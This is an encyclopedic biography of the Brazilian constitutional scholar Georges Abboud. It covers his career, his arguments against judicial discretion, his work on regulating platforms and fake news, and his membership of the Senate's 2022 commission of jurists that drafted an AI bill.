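# Georges Abboud: Constitutional Scholar and Member of Brazil's 2022 Senate Commission on AI

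## Education, teaching posts and law practice

Georges Abboud is a Brazilian law professor and practising advocate, and his CV covers the two roles about equally. His field is constitutional process, which deals with the procedures courts use to test laws and official acts against the constitution, and with the effects of their rulings. He teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) and at the Brazilian Institute of Education, Development and Research (IDP), a private institution based in Brasília. In 2022 he sat on the commission of jurists that drafted an AI law for the Brazilian Senate.

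Much of the public information about Abboud's career comes from Abboud himself. The longest account, FAPESP's *Georges Abboud*, is a researcher profile on the website of the São Paulo state research foundation. FAPESP took the text from Lattes, the national database in which Brazilian researchers write and update their own CVs. IDP and the legal press separately confirm his main teaching posts and a law-firm partnership. The CV is the only source for his work as an expert witness, his post at the São Paulo industry federation and an academic title that FAPESP translates as "Lecturer". It is fairly up to date, since FAPESP dates the page's figures to 30 August 2025 and the text already lists the sixth edition of his treatise, *Processo Constitucional Brasileiro* (2026).

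### Degrees

The only trace of Abboud's years before his postgraduate degrees is the funding record of FAPESP, which paid for three research scholarships, all completed. It lists his affiliation at the time of his last proposal as the Franca campus of São Paulo State University (UNESP), a public university. He may well have taken his law degree there, since FAPESP awards research scholarships to undergraduates and his master's and doctorate both came from PUC-SP. But the affiliation could also reflect a later research project at Franca, and neither FAPESP nor IDP names his first degree.

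The master's and the doctorate are better documented, but their dates are uncertain. IDP's staff profile, *Georges Abboud*, gives the doctorate's field as diffuse and collective rights. In Brazil these are rights that belong to a group or to the public at large, such as the right to a clean environment, and that prosecutors and associations can enforce in collective lawsuits. The only firm date from his postgraduate years is 6 October 2009, which the catalogue entry gives for his PUC-SP thesis, *Sentenças interpretativas, coisa julgada e súmula vinculante* (2009). The entry doesn't name the degree, but the thesis is about constitutional procedure, so it is more likely to be his master's dissertation than a doctoral thesis in diffuse and collective rights.

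FAPESP describes Abboud as "Master, Doctor and Lecturer in Law from PUC-SP". "Lecturer" is almost certainly a clumsy translation of *livre-docente*, since the phrase lists it with his degrees as something the university granted. *Livre-docência* is a Brazilian teaching qualification above the doctorate, comparable to the German *Habilitation*. Candidates write a further thesis and submit it to a formal competition, as Perez did at the University of São Paulo (*O Controle Jurisdicional da Discricionariedade Administrativa*, 2018). PUC-SP also grants the title. Carrazza, one of its emeritus professors, received his in 1985, seven years after his doctorate, according to the CV note to *Discurso proferido pelo Professor Roque Antonio Carrazza*. It is unclear when Abboud obtained the title. IDP's profile mentions only his master's and doctorate, which suggests that the title came later or that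 IDP left it out.

### The court and the procedures he studies

The title of the 2009 thesis translates roughly as "Interpretive rulings, *res judicata* and the binding summary". An interpretive ruling leaves the text of a law in force but requires or rules out one of its possible meanings. *Res judicata* is the rule that a dispute cannot be reopened after a final judgment. The binding summary is a concept from Brazilian constitutional law.

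The Supreme Federal Court (STF) is Brazil's highest court on constitutional questions. The president nominates its eleven justices, the Senate confirms them, and they must retire at 75. The STF handles a much wider range of cases than a European constitutional court. It hears direct challenges to legislation, decides constitutional appeals from ordinary lawsuits, and tries senior politicians for crimes. The Superior Court of Justice is the highest court on ordinary federal law.

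Diffuse review lets any judge refuse to apply an unconstitutional law in an ordinary case. Brazil adopted it from the United States with the republican constitution of 1891. Suppose the tax authority sues a company for a tax, and the company argues that the tax is unconstitutional. A trial judge who agrees decides the case without applying the statute. In principle the statute remains in force for everyone else, and another judge may still apply it. But in an appeal court, a small panel cannot disregard a statute on its own. An absolute majority of the full court or of its special body must vote to do so. The losing side can try to take the constitutional question to the STF, which in recent decades has given its rulings in such appeals an effect well beyond the two parties.

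In abstract review, the STF judges a law itself through a direct action, without an injured party or underlying dispute. The constitution limits who may bring such an action to a list that includes the president, state governors, the prosecutor-general, the federal council of the bar, parties with seats in Congress, and national confederations of unions or employers. If the justices strike the law down, the ruling applies to everyone and binds other courts and the public administration. By a two-thirds vote, they may also limit the ruling's effects in time, for example by letting the law lapse only from a future date. Abboud's treatise covers abstract review in two chapters totaling some 300 pages, and diffuse review in one chapter of about 65 pages.

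A binding summary (*súmula vinculante*) is a short statement, often a single sentence, of the STF's settled case law on a constitutional question. Eight of the eleven justices can adopt one after repeated decisions on the question, and all other courts and public authorities must then follow it. Congress remains free to legislate otherwise. Constitutional Amendment 45 introduced the device in 2004. Another PUC-SP thesis, *A súmula com efeito vinculante no direito tributário* (2009), sketches the history of Brazilian precedent, in which the amendment was a turning point. A well-known summary from 2008 restricts handcuffs to cases of resistance, risk of flight or danger, and requires officers to justify their use in writing. Anyone harmed by a breach can complain directly to the STF, which can quash the judgment or annul the administrative act. Abboud wrote about the reach and limits of the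 summaries' binding force less than five years after they were introduced.

### Teaching posts

FAPESP's summary lists two posts in the present tense: professor of civil procedure at PUC-SP, and professor of procedural and constitutional law at IDP. IDP's undated profile also lists both and describes his PUC-SP teaching as undergraduate. At IDP he belongs to the master's programme in constitutional law, and his courses there include one on proceedings and appeals in the higher courts. He also teaches on the doctorate and on a master's programme in Teresina, a state capital in the north-east. IDP's event notice *Activism and judicial discretion* (2022) lists him as one of its professors on 10 November of that year, when he and a colleague, Guilherme Pupe, launched books on judicial activism and discretion.

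IDP's profile also lists him as teaching civil procedure on the master's and doctoral programmes at FADISP, a private law school in São Paulo, and on a specialist course at the Brazilian Academy of Constitutional Law. FAPESP's more recent text includes neither post. Both were probably earlier appointments, but no source gives the year either began or ended, and a short CV can omit a job its author still holds. The same caution applies to his roles at the Brazilian Association of Procedural Law, where IDP lists him as a founding member and academic director.

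### Advocacy, opinions and the industry federation

According to his CV, Abboud has more than a decade of experience in "strategic and highly complex litigation", in both public and private law. The best-documented stage of that practice is a partnership at Warde Advogados, a São Paulo business law firm. The Latin American Lawyer's *Warde announces a new partner* reports that the firm brought him in to build up its constitutional process area, and also mentions his work before the higher courts. The role matched his academic speciality, which is commercially useful in Brazil because a company that loses a dispute over a tax or regulation can often reframe it as a constitutional one and appeal as far as the STF.

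Walfrido Jorge Warde Júnior and Rudi Alberto Lehmann Júnior founded Warde Advogados in 1996. The firm presents itself in Migalhas' *Warde Advogados*, an entry in a Brazilian legal press directory, as a practice that takes on a small number of difficult business cases each year. Legal 500's *Warde Advogados*, an entry in an international guide to law firms, lists Abboud as the litigation group's constitutional law specialist. It credits Warde, who leads the group, with clients in banking, infrastructure, energy and media, but neither Legal 500 nor The Latin American Lawyer names any of Abboud's own clients.

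He has been a partner there, but it is uncertain whether he still is. The announcement and the guide entry are both undated, and in its later summary FAPESP calls him a lawyer without naming a firm.

Besides his work as an advocate, Abboud is a legal consultant. In Brazil this often means writing a *parecer*, a formal opinion that a party commissions from a respected jurist and files with the court in support of its case. The jurist argues as a scholar, with footnotes, but the client chooses the question and pays the fee. Abboud's opinions fill four volumes, published as *Pareceres*, which his CV lists among his books alongside his treatises. An argument in these volumes may have begun as one side of a lawsuit, so the type of text matters when citing his published views.

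On his CV, he also lists work as an expert witness on substantive and procedural law in international litigation, but he names no cases. Courts and arbitrators outside Brazil sometimes have to apply unfamiliar Brazilian law, and they hear specialists explain it.

His CV also lists him as the current technical coordinator of the Superior Council for Legal Affairs at FIESP, the federation that represents industrial employers in the state of São Paulo. The council's acronym, CONJUR, is also the name of a well-known Brazilian legal news site. FAPESP reproduces the job title without a starting date or a description of the duties, and does not link the post to technology regulation. Abboud therefore holds a role in an organised business group as well as at a university. As a state federation, FIESP cannot bring a direct action before the STF; among industrial employers, that right belongs to the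 national confederation.

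## Constitutional process and the limits of judicial discretion

In much of his academic work, Abboud argues that the law never leaves a judge free to choose among several acceptable answers. Lawyers call this supposed freedom judicial discretion, and Abboud thinks it has no place in a constitutional democracy. In his earliest known work, he approached the problem through procedure, examining how far an STF ruling binds other judges.

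### How far a ruling binds

The subtitle of his 2009 thesis, *Sentenças interpretativas, coisa julgada e súmula vinculante*, refers to the reach and limits of a ruling's *erga omnes* effect ("towards everyone") and its binding effect on other courts and the public administration. An interpretive ruling makes it harder for courts and officials to tell what they must follow, because the statute remains in force. Suppose the STF upholds a pension law on condition that officials read "spouse" to include unmarried partners, and a judge then meets the same word in a health insurance law. The judge must apply the STF's reasons to the second law if those reasons are binding, but may consider the question afresh if only the result is.

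An early book by Abboud covers the same subjects, and its headings state his positions. He holds that the reasons given for a ruling are not binding and that the ruling itself does not bind Congress, which may pass the same law again, although he thinks it can incur liability by doing so. He also argues that a ruling that finds a law constitutional should not be binding, because he thinks this would threaten the independence of lower judges. That view conflicts with the text of the constitution, since a 1993 amendment created an action for confirming that a law is valid and made the outcome binding. The 2009 thesis probably took similar positions, given how closely its topics match the book's.

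Abboud is just as wary of binding summaries. He likens them to *assentos*, general rulings that Portugal's supreme court once used to settle conflicts in the case law, rather than to English or American precedents. A common-law judge who follows a precedent has to compare the facts of two cases, but a summary comes without the facts, so it works much like a statute. Abboud concludes that judges should treat it as one, which means they have to interpret it before they apply it and may refuse to apply it if it conflicts with the constitution. This would weaken a device that Congress introduced to stop lower courts from reopening settled questions. But Abboud wanted to judge courts more by the quality of their decisions than by the number of cases they clear, and he named discretion as the main theoretical cause of legal uncertainty in Brazil.

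### The argument against discretion

Abboud published a book on the subject, *Discricionariedade administrativa e judicial*, in 2014. It may have grown out of his doctorate. Abboud (2019) presents the argument more briefly in *Uma visão pós-positivista sobre o direito e as consequências das decisões judiciais*, an article on "post-positivism" and the place of consequences in legal reasoning.

Abboud opens the article with Nazi Germany. He argues that the Nazis left much of the old legal order standing and got what they wanted by having judges reinterpret it through deliberately vague principles, such as the interests of the German people's community. In his view, strict adherence to the written law would have hindered the regime. He therefore rejects the claim by prominent Brazilian jurists that legal positivism, the theory that a law's validity depends on its source and not on its moral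 merit, left German lawyers defenceless against evil statutes. His own criticism of positivism is that it leaves the judge's final choice uncontrolled.

Abboud mainly criticizes Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist. Kelsen held that legal scholarship can only list the possible meanings of a text, which together form a frame. The judge chooses among them by an act of will, and legal science cannot determine whether the choice was right. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, reached a similar position from the "open texture" of language. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may not settle whether roller skates are banned, so the judge has to choose.

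For Abboud, discretion means that the judge acts outside the law and the result is a matter of chance. Following the Brazilian legal theorist Lenio Streck, he argues that judges wrongly believe they may set aside legislation in force, decide by personal conscience, or invent principles with no basis in legislation.

Abboud also uses the distinction between weak and strong discretion made by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A sergeant ordered to pick the five most experienced soldiers has weak discretion, because the choice requires judgement and can be wrong. If the order is to pick any five, the sergeant has strong discretion, and people can criticise the choice but cannot call it a mistake. Abboud denies that judges ever have strong discretion.

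Abboud instead draws on hermeneutics, the theory of how people understand texts. He takes from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer the idea that understanding a text always produces something new, and that the interpreter's place in history shapes the result. He also uses the German jurist Friedrich Müller's distinction between a legal text and a legal norm. The text is what the legislature prints, but the norm comes into being only when someone works out what the text requires in a concrete case. A judge therefore cannot deduce a judgment mechanically from a statute.

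In Abboud's account, judges help to make the norm, but this gives them less freedom than it first appears to, because the constitution, the statutes and the court's own earlier decisions limit what they can defend. He expects legal theory to prescribe how judges should decide as well as describe what they do.

Since 2018, article 20 of Brazil's general statute on the application of laws has required judges to consider the practical consequences of their decisions. Out of the same concern, Abboud reads the article narrowly. In his view, consequences cannot make an unlawful act lawful, so a court may not decide whether a tax is constitutional by asking what the ruling would cost the treasury. A court may consider consequences when setting the extent of a ruling, for example by adding transitional rules for people who relied on the old case law. He takes from the Scottish legal philosopher Neil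 MacCormick the requirement that judges use only reasons they would accept in every similar case, including future ones. He also wants evidence for any predicted effect, and wants the parties to debate it.

### The treatise and judicial activism

*Processo Constitucional Brasileiro* puts theory before procedure. In the sixth edition, Abboud spends some 540 pages on legal thought, democracy and constitutional courts before the first chapter on abstract review. The opening chapter, on the "normative discourse of modernity", takes up more than 300 of those pages and is followed by a much shorter one on postmodernity. The later chapters extend beyond the courts to arbitration, international dialogue and public administration. Abboud had already addressed public administration in his early book, where he argued that officials, and not only judges, may refuse to apply an unconstitutional law, and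 that they have no discretion when they do.

Abboud also devoted a book to postmodernity, *Direito Constitucional Pós-Moderno*, which FAPESP lists in a second edition. In the 2019 article, Abboud took from the German theorist Thomas Vesting the point that no legislator can foresee every use of a text, so courts, lawyers, officials and law faculties all share in developing the law. The book's thesis may be similar, but the title alone does not confirm this.

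Abboud covers judicial activism in a chapter of more than 130 pages in the treatise and in a separate book, *Ativismo Judicial*. He also wrote about it in 2019 with Gilmar Mendes, an STF justice. According to Miranda, Viana and Dourado, in *Ativismo judicial*, the two distinguish the Brazilian use of the term from the American one and warn against discretionary decisions that depart from the 1988 constitution. In the article on consequences, Abboud describes activist judges as replacing the legal basis of a decision with some greater good, such as efficiency or the fight against corruption.

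On this account, activism is judicial discretion put into practice, whether the judge's preferences come from the left or the right. A court can strike down many laws or defy public opinion without being activist, and Abboud praises the STF when it protects rights against a temporary majority.

### The Bendine case

Abboud applies his theory to four STF decisions from 2018 and 2019, all tied to corruption. One concerned Aldemir Bendine, a former head of the state oil company Petrobras. A federal court in Curitiba had convicted him in Operation Lava Jato ("Car Wash"), the country's largest corruption investigation. Some of his co-defendants had made deals with prosecutors and given evidence against him. The trial court had set a single deadline for everyone's closing arguments, so Bendine could not reply to the cooperating defendants' arguments in his own.

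On 27 August 2019 a panel of the STF annulled the conviction. The rapporteur, Edson Fachin, dissented. Article 403 of the code of criminal procedure governs closing arguments and does not distinguish cooperating defendants from others. Abboud sides with the majority, which included Mendes, his co-author. He draws no conclusion from the omission, because the code dates from 1941, long before the 2013 law on cooperation agreements. He argues that a cooperating defendant in effect assists the prosecution, so the accused must have the chance to answer under the constitution's guarantee of a full defence.

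The ruling illustrates Müller's distinction between text and norm. The text of article 403 did not change, but the norm did once the court read the article together with the constitution and a newer institution. Critics feared the ruling would undo other Lava Jato convictions. Abboud gives that fear no weight, because damage to an investigation is not a legal reason to deny someone a defence.

He reached the opposite conclusion about a May 2018 ruling in which the STF limited its jurisdiction over politicians to crimes committed in office and connected with it. The constitution contains no such limit, and Abboud objects that the court set aside part of the express text to satisfy an anonymous "social feeling" about impunity.

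The contrast is weaker than Abboud suggests. Luís Roberto Barroso, the rapporteur, also appealed to constitutional principles, including equality. In both cases the court drew a distinction that is not in the text and justified it with a principle. Abboud may well be correct that the right to a defence bears directly on the order of closing arguments, while equality has much less bearing on which court should try a senator. But that is a judgement about the weight of principles, on which competent lawyers disagree.

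### Do hard cases leave a choice?

The other two decisions show the difficulty more clearly. In March 2019 the justices of Brazil's highest court ruled six to five that electoral courts should try ordinary crimes connected with electoral ones. Abboud agreed with the majority and thought the constitution and the codes settled the matter without much difficulty, but five justices disagreed. In July the court's president, Dias Toffoli, barred the tax authority from passing bank and tax data to prosecutors without a judge's permission. Abboud thought the order was correct on the merits, though he criticised its suspension of limitation periods. Later that year the full court allowed the sharing.

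If each of these questions had one correct answer, a large part of the court got it wrong. Followers of Hart have a simpler explanation, which is that the legal materials didn't settle the questions, so the justices chose. On their view, a judge who has to claim that the law determined the result will hide the choice and the values behind it, and the public can't debate them. Barroso (2018) is more open about what courts do. He writes that constitutional courts protect minorities but also have a representative role and, occasionally, an "enlightened" one, and he considers the border between law and politics difficult to draw.

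Dworkin replied that disagreement proves little, since people also disagree about questions that have an answer. Abboud relies more on the duty to give reasons. The judge has to show why a solution is legally better than every alternative put forward, and has to follow it in later cases of the same kind. A judge who departs from earlier case law has more to justify. Judgments written this way would open the reasoning to criticism.

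That answers the charge of concealment well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that only one answer exists, because two judges can both meet the standard and still disagree. Abboud qualifies his claim, writing that article 20, properly read, should lead to the elimination "or at least mitigation" of discretion. Mitigation is much easier to defend. His theory still works as a set of rules for writing judgments even if Hart is right about hard cases.

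Nóbrega (2021) examines discretion as a strategy and its legal validity in *Jurisdi(scri)ção*, a doctoral thesis that Abboud supervised at IDP. Streck and Mendes sat on the examining board. By then, they and Abboud had also served on a commission to rewrite the law of constitutional process.

### The Chamber of Deputies commission

Rodrigo Maia, then president of the lower house of Congress, created that commission on 24 November 2020. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato do Presidente de 24/11/2020* (2020) names Mendes, a founder of IDP, as chair and lists 23 other members, including the constitutional scholar Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet as rapporteur. They worked without pay and had 150 days, and the chair could ask for an extension. Their mandate covered abstract review, appeals to the STF and several remedies that individuals can use against public authorities.

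Three months later, Abboud and two colleagues invited scholars to contribute to a book of reform proposals. In *Propostas para a reforma do processo constitucional brasileiro*, Vale, Quintas and Abboud (2021) argued that constitutional process is a discipline with its own theory and that undergraduates should learn it as one. They also wanted more uniform procedures, because Brazil has an unusual number and variety of constitutional actions. They left open how much a new statute should cover and whether one set of general rules could guide both abstract and diffuse review.

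The resulting bill, which Deputy Marcos Pereira introduced as Bill 3640/2023, is narrower than the mandate. It regulates the direct actions before the STF and makes a few changes to the code of civil procedure, but does not change the individual remedies. *Projeto de Lei nº 3.640, de 2023* (Manente, 2023), the rapporteur's report for the Chamber's constitution and justice committee, reprints long extracts from the commission's explanation. Under the draft, a single justice could suspend a law only in very exceptional situations, and the suspension would go to the full court at its next session. Parties could settle constitutional disputes under the court's supervision. The draft also defined when the STF may add to a statute or alter its meaning, and required dialogue with Congress for the more far-reaching changes.

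Some of this is close to Abboud's own writing. The commission separates text from norm, asserts the autonomy of constitutional process, and presents its definitions of the court's powers as a way to reduce judicial discretion. But it also openly favours a "consequentialist" approach, including when the court limits a ruling's effects in time. In a heading in his early book, Abboud wrote that courts cannot use that power for consequentialist ends. He may have softened this view by 2019, when he accepted consequences as a guide to the extent of a ruling. The explanation represents all 24 members, and at least one other member, Streck, shared Abboud's views on discretion, so it is not evidence of what Abboud himself drafted.

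Manente supported the bill but found one provision unconstitutional because it would have let the attorney-general of the Union argue against a challenged law, although the constitution gives that official the task of defending it. The committee adopted a substitute text, Câmara dos Deputados' *Substitutivo adotado pela CCJC ao Projeto de Lei nº 3.640, de 2023* (2025), which opens with a section on the principles of constitutional process. The bill would repeal the two 1999 statutes that now govern the direct actions. It reached the Senate in December 2025, and Senado Federal's record, *Projeto de Lei n° 3640, de 2023* (2025), still showed it awaiting dispatch in August 2026.

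## Digital platforms and regulated self-regulation

Before Abboud's first known publication on digital platforms, Brazilian law sent most disputes over online posts to a judge. Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 statute on rights and duties online, made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. The statute had two exceptions, one for copyright and one for intimate images shared without consent, where a notice from the victim was enough (Massaro and Reis, *From Shield to Scrutiny*, 2025). Platforms could still delete posts under their own rules, as the country's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) stressed in its *Nota pública sobre a constitucionalidade do artigo 19 do Marco Civil*, but they had no general duty to act when someone complained.

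The 2018 presidential election strained this arrangement. False stories spread widely during the campaign, and candidates took their complaints to the higher courts, whose procedures Abboud teaches. Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, argues that hate speech and fake news need a faster remedy than court-ordered removal. Abboud's book on the subject was first published in 2019. He is not known to have explained why he took up the subject, but the timing and his choice of collaborators suggest an interest in what could replace judges as the first to hear complaints.

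### *Fake News e Regulação*

Abboud edited the book with Nelson Nery Jr., a law professor at PUC-SP, and Ricardo Campos. Desinformante (2023), a Brazilian site that covers disinformation, describes Campos as a lecturer at Goethe University Frankfurt and director of the Legal Grounds for Privacy Design institute. The book went through three editions between 2019 and 2021. Luís Roberto Barroso, then an STF justice, and Luna van Brussel Barroso wrote the preface to the third. They accept that nobody owns the truth in an open society, but hold that society must fight lies spread in bad faith.

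The third edition of *Fake news e regulação*, edited by Abboud, Nery Jr. and Campos (2021), has nineteen chapters. Dias Toffoli, another STF justice, writes the opening chapter, on disinformation and free expression. Nery Jr. and Rosa Maria de Andrade Nery write about civil liability for harm caused by fake news, and other Brazilian authors discuss elections, including whether the state has a duty to combat electoral disinformation. German scholars write much of the rest. Martin Eifert analyses Germany's network enforcement law, which the book also prints in full, and Karl-Heinz Ladeur discusses "cyber courts" for people whose personality rights a post has violated. Thomas Vesting, whose work Abboud used in his 2019 article on consequences, writes about artificial intelligence and the public sphere. Cueva, who later chaired the Senate's AI commission, writes about alternatives for removing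 fake news.

Abboud's own contribution is chapter 4, written with Campos. Its title translates as "Regulated self-regulation as a model of proceduralized law", with the subtitle "Regulation of social networks and proceduralization". An earlier version appeared in the 2020 edition.

Amato (2021), in *Fake news*, an article in the Senate's law journal, explains what "proceduralized" means here. A legislature can write a precise rule that attaches a set consequence to an act, or it can set a goal and let officials choose the means. Proceduralized law leaves the decision to someone else and regulates how they reach it, for example by requiring them to hear both sides and give reasons. Amato thinks precise rules are poorly suited to social networks, because the technology is new and a few multinational companies control it. He also worries that vague principles would give public authorities too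 much power over private communication.

This reasoning comes from the systems theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law, politics, the economy and the mass media as separate systems, each with its own logic. On that view, the state cannot steer the media in detail from outside, but it can require media companies to organise themselves in ways that courts and the public can check. Amato cites Abboud and Campos's chapter for the concepts and thinks they clearly inspired the Brazilian Senate's bill on fake news.

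Abboud therefore shares responsibility for the general model and its procedural basis. Campos and Juliano Maranhão wrote the chapter on its constitutional foundations in Brazil, although constitutional law is Abboud's field. According to Pedrosa's *O Estado e o direito na regulação das plataformas*, Campos also made a broader argument in his Frankfurt doctoral thesis, that the nation-state is no longer the main scheme by which society is divided. Co-writing one chapter with Campos does not commit Abboud to that claim, or to every deadline and fine in the German law.

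### How the model divides the work

The Senate passed the fake news bill, Bill 2630/2020, in June 2020, and Amato treats its Article 31 as a detailed version of regulated self-regulation. The statute would require social networks and messaging services to provide complaint channels, a procedure for suspending inauthentic accounts, and regular public reports on their actions. Within that framework, the companies' own self-regulatory body would write the rules on what users may post and could issue *súmulas* like those of the courts.

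A Council for Transparency and Responsibility on the Internet, with members from the state and civil society, would certify the self-regulatory body and receive the reports, but would not judge individual posts. Amato adds that for any such scheme to work, those who evaluate a company must not answer to its managers, somebody must investigate complaints and punish breaches, and the people affected need a say, which could range from a hearing to a veto.

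The bill stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, where its rapporteur withdrew it from a scheduled vote in May 2023. Germany, by contrast, used a version of the model for several years.

### One complaint under the German law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) dates from 2017 and applied in full from January 2018 to commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. It set rules for how these networks had to handle complaints about posts that might amount to certain existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred or defamation, and created no new speech offences.

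Suppose a post says that a named baker in Leipzig has a conviction for child abuse. The baker reports it through the network's required form, and the network must review the report promptly. It would have 24 hours to remove or block an obviously criminal post, but whether this post is illegal depends on whether the conviction exists, so it has about a week. It may take longer if it needs to establish the facts, and may ask the user who posted the claim for evidence.

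The network can also hand the case to an independent body if it agrees in advance to follow the decision. This step is self-regulation in the narrow sense. The industry funds the body, but a government agency, the Federal Office of Justice, must first recognise it and check that its examiners are independent and competent. FSM, an association that had worked on protecting minors online, took on the role in 2020 and used panels of outside lawyers.

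Whoever decides, the network must tell both the baker and the author what was decided and why. After a 2021 amendment, either could also demand that the network review the decision. Both can still go to court, the baker over the defamation and the author to have a lawful post restored. Matthias Kettemann and Anna Sophia Tiedeke's chapter in the Brazilian book is about lawsuits to restore posts.

The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million for failures of organisation, such as having no working complaints procedure, but would not normally fine it for a single wrong decision. If the case depended on whether a particular post was criminal, the office had to ask a court first. In 2019 it fined Facebook €2 million for a transparency report that left out many of the complaints the company had received. Germany repealed most of the law in 2024, when the European Union's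 Digital Services Act took over its function with broader duties and no fixed 24-hour limit.

### Censorship, excessive removal and supervision

Many critics of NetzDG called it private censorship because it left companies to decide what the criminal law forbids. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro's government used a similar argument against the platforms' own moderation when it issued a provisional decree to restrict removals in September 2021. In a statement quoted in *Construindo novos consensos para proteger a liberdade de expressão na internet* (2021), the government complained of arbitrary and unexplained deletions that violated free expression and the right to a defence. The Senate's president sent the decree back within days.

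Supporters of the model can accept much of that complaint. Platforms delete posts under their terms of use whether or not a statute tells them to, so a law that requires reasons and an appeal gives users protection they would otherwise lack. Germany's Federal Court of Justice imposed similar requirements in July 2021, when it held that Facebook must tell users when it deletes a post, explain the decision and reconsider it after hearing them. These procedures answer the complaint less well where the statute itself pushes a company to delete more, because even a fair hearing takes place before a moderator employed by a business with money at stake.

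NetzDG gave networks an incentive to delete too much, because they risked a fine for leaving up too many criminal posts but not for deleting lawful ones. In the first half of 2018, the period covered by their first reports, YouTube removed about 27% of the items that users had reported under the law and Twitter about 11%, so neither was automatically deleting everything reported. These figures don't show how many removals were mistakes, and the networks also deleted posts under their own rules. The law reduced the pressure to delete by allowing more time for difficult cases, providing the option of outside review and focusing on organisational failures.

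Supervision is harder to defend. Amato concedes that companies may capture the body meant to watch them, and expects the interest groups on a mixed council to keep one another in check. That could work for groups with staff and lawyers, but Amato also warns that not everyone affected is organised enough to negotiate, and a person like the baker would have no seat on the council. The German arrangement relied less on this balance because a public agency could issue fines, but the agency depended largely on figures that the companies compiled themselves.

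### What the STF did to Article 19

With the fake news bill stalled, the STF changed the law instead. Brega (2023), in *A regulação de conteúdo nas redes sociais*, had compared NetzDG with the Brazilian rules to ask whether a platform should be liable for refusing to delete a post after a notice. On 26 June 2025 the court decided that platforms should be liable in many such cases. Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability* reports a vote of eight to three. The majority found Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it no longer gave enough protection against disinformation and crime online. The STF's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, names André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Kassio Nunes Marques as the dissenters.

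The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2025), named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, criticised the new duty of care as uncertain and objected to the presumption of liability for some content. Several parties asked the court to clarify the ruling. On 17 June 2026 the justices unanimously approved a revised text and made it final at once, as Coutinho (2026) reports in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem*. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* describes the changes as refinements that leave the structure of the 2025 ruling in place. For example, the text now expressly makes a platform jointly liable with whoever wrote the post.

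The full text, which a federal appeals court reprinted in TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), applies until Congress legislates:

| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and other unlawful acts | It leaves the post up after a notice, unless careful review shows reasonable doubt that the post is unlawful |
| Attacks on a person's honour | It disobeys a court order, as under the old rule |
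| Paid advertising and artificial distribution | The law presumes fault even without a notice; the platform must prove that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Listed grave crimes, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and attacks on democracy | It fails systemically to prevent or remove such content; for an isolated post, the notice rule applies |
| Email, private messages and closed video or voice meetings | It disobeys a court order, as under the old rule |
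| Online marketplaces | The consumer code decides |

The baker falsely accused of child abuse would fare worse in Brazil than in Germany. Brazilian law treats the accusation as an attack on honour, so a platform may remove it after a notice but risks liability only if it ignores a court order. But if a judge has already found the accusation unlawful, social networks must remove identical copies after a notice alone.

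The ruling also brings part of regulated self-regulation into Brazilian law. Platforms must adopt and publish their own rules, which must include a notice system, due process and annual transparency reports. They must review the rules periodically and offer a contact channel to everyone, including people without an account. These duties resemble Article 31 of the stalled bill, but the court set up no council and assigned no agency to certify the rules. It called on Congress to legislate and noted that the executive has its own powers to regulate and inspect. Until one of them acts, a platform could publish a procedure that formally satisfies the ruling but apply it badly.

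The ruling also leaves platforms with an incentive to remove posts too readily. If a platform removes a post under the rules on grave crimes, the user may ask a court to restore it, but the platform owes no compensation even if the user wins. The exception for reasonable doubt, which the court added in 2026, gives platforms a reason to keep disputed posts up in ordinary cases.

Abboud has made no known public comment on the 2025 ruling or its revision. Toffoli, who wrote one of the leading opinions in the case, and Barroso, who presided over the court in June 2025, both contributed to his book, but this does not show that the justices took the self-regulation duties from Abboud and Campos.

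## The 2022 Senate commission and the AI bill

By early 2022 Brazil's Congress was considering three AI bills. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed Bill 21/2020, a short text consisting mostly of principles, and two senators had each proposed a bill, 5051/2019 and 872/2021. On 17 February Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, signed Act 4/2022, which created a temporary commission of jurists to draft one text that could replace all three. Abboud was one of its eighteen members.

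### Members, hearings and report

Cueva, who had written for Abboud's book on fake news, chaired the commission. The rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection specialist who teaches at IDP. Several other members came from the same field, including Danilo Doneda and Bruno Bioni. Miriam Wimmer worked at the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD). Juliano Maranhão, another contributor to the fake news book, had lectured on AI since the 1990s.

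The commission had 120 days from its first meeting on 30 March, and in July it got 120 more. Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the speech Cueva gave when he delivered the report, describes the work. The members heard more than fifty specialists on twelve panels over four days in April and May. They also received 102 written contributions. A seminar in June brought in foreign speakers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two officials of the European Commission.

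On 18 May the members formed five subgroups, which later wrote the chapters of the draft. The subgroups covered concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. The commission adopted its final report on 1 December 2022 and delivered it to Pacheco five days later.

### What Abboud said

Abboud's fullest known statement to the commission is from its first meeting, where Cueva gave each member about three minutes to speak. According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he called new technologies the greatest challenge the state now faces, because they cause a "crise de estatalidade", roughly a crisis in the state's ability to govern. He said that traditional methods of regulation and decision often fail to deal with these technologies, and that the state is often afraid to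 try. He saw the commission as an answer to that fear.

He added that the commission had a duty to the courts as well as to the legislature, because judges would decide AI disputes better if it did its work well. He said it also had a duty to Brazilian society, much of which had so far seen more of technology's harms than of the benefits it can bring when well regulated.

The remark about judges fits his older work, because a theory that requires judges to find their answers in the law depends heavily on the quality of the law. But Abboud did not make that connection, and he named no right or rule he wanted in the draft. Some colleagues were more specific. Wimmer asked for room for self-regulation, co-regulation and codes of conduct, which is closer to the model in Abboud's chapter with Ricardo Campos than anything Abboud said that day.

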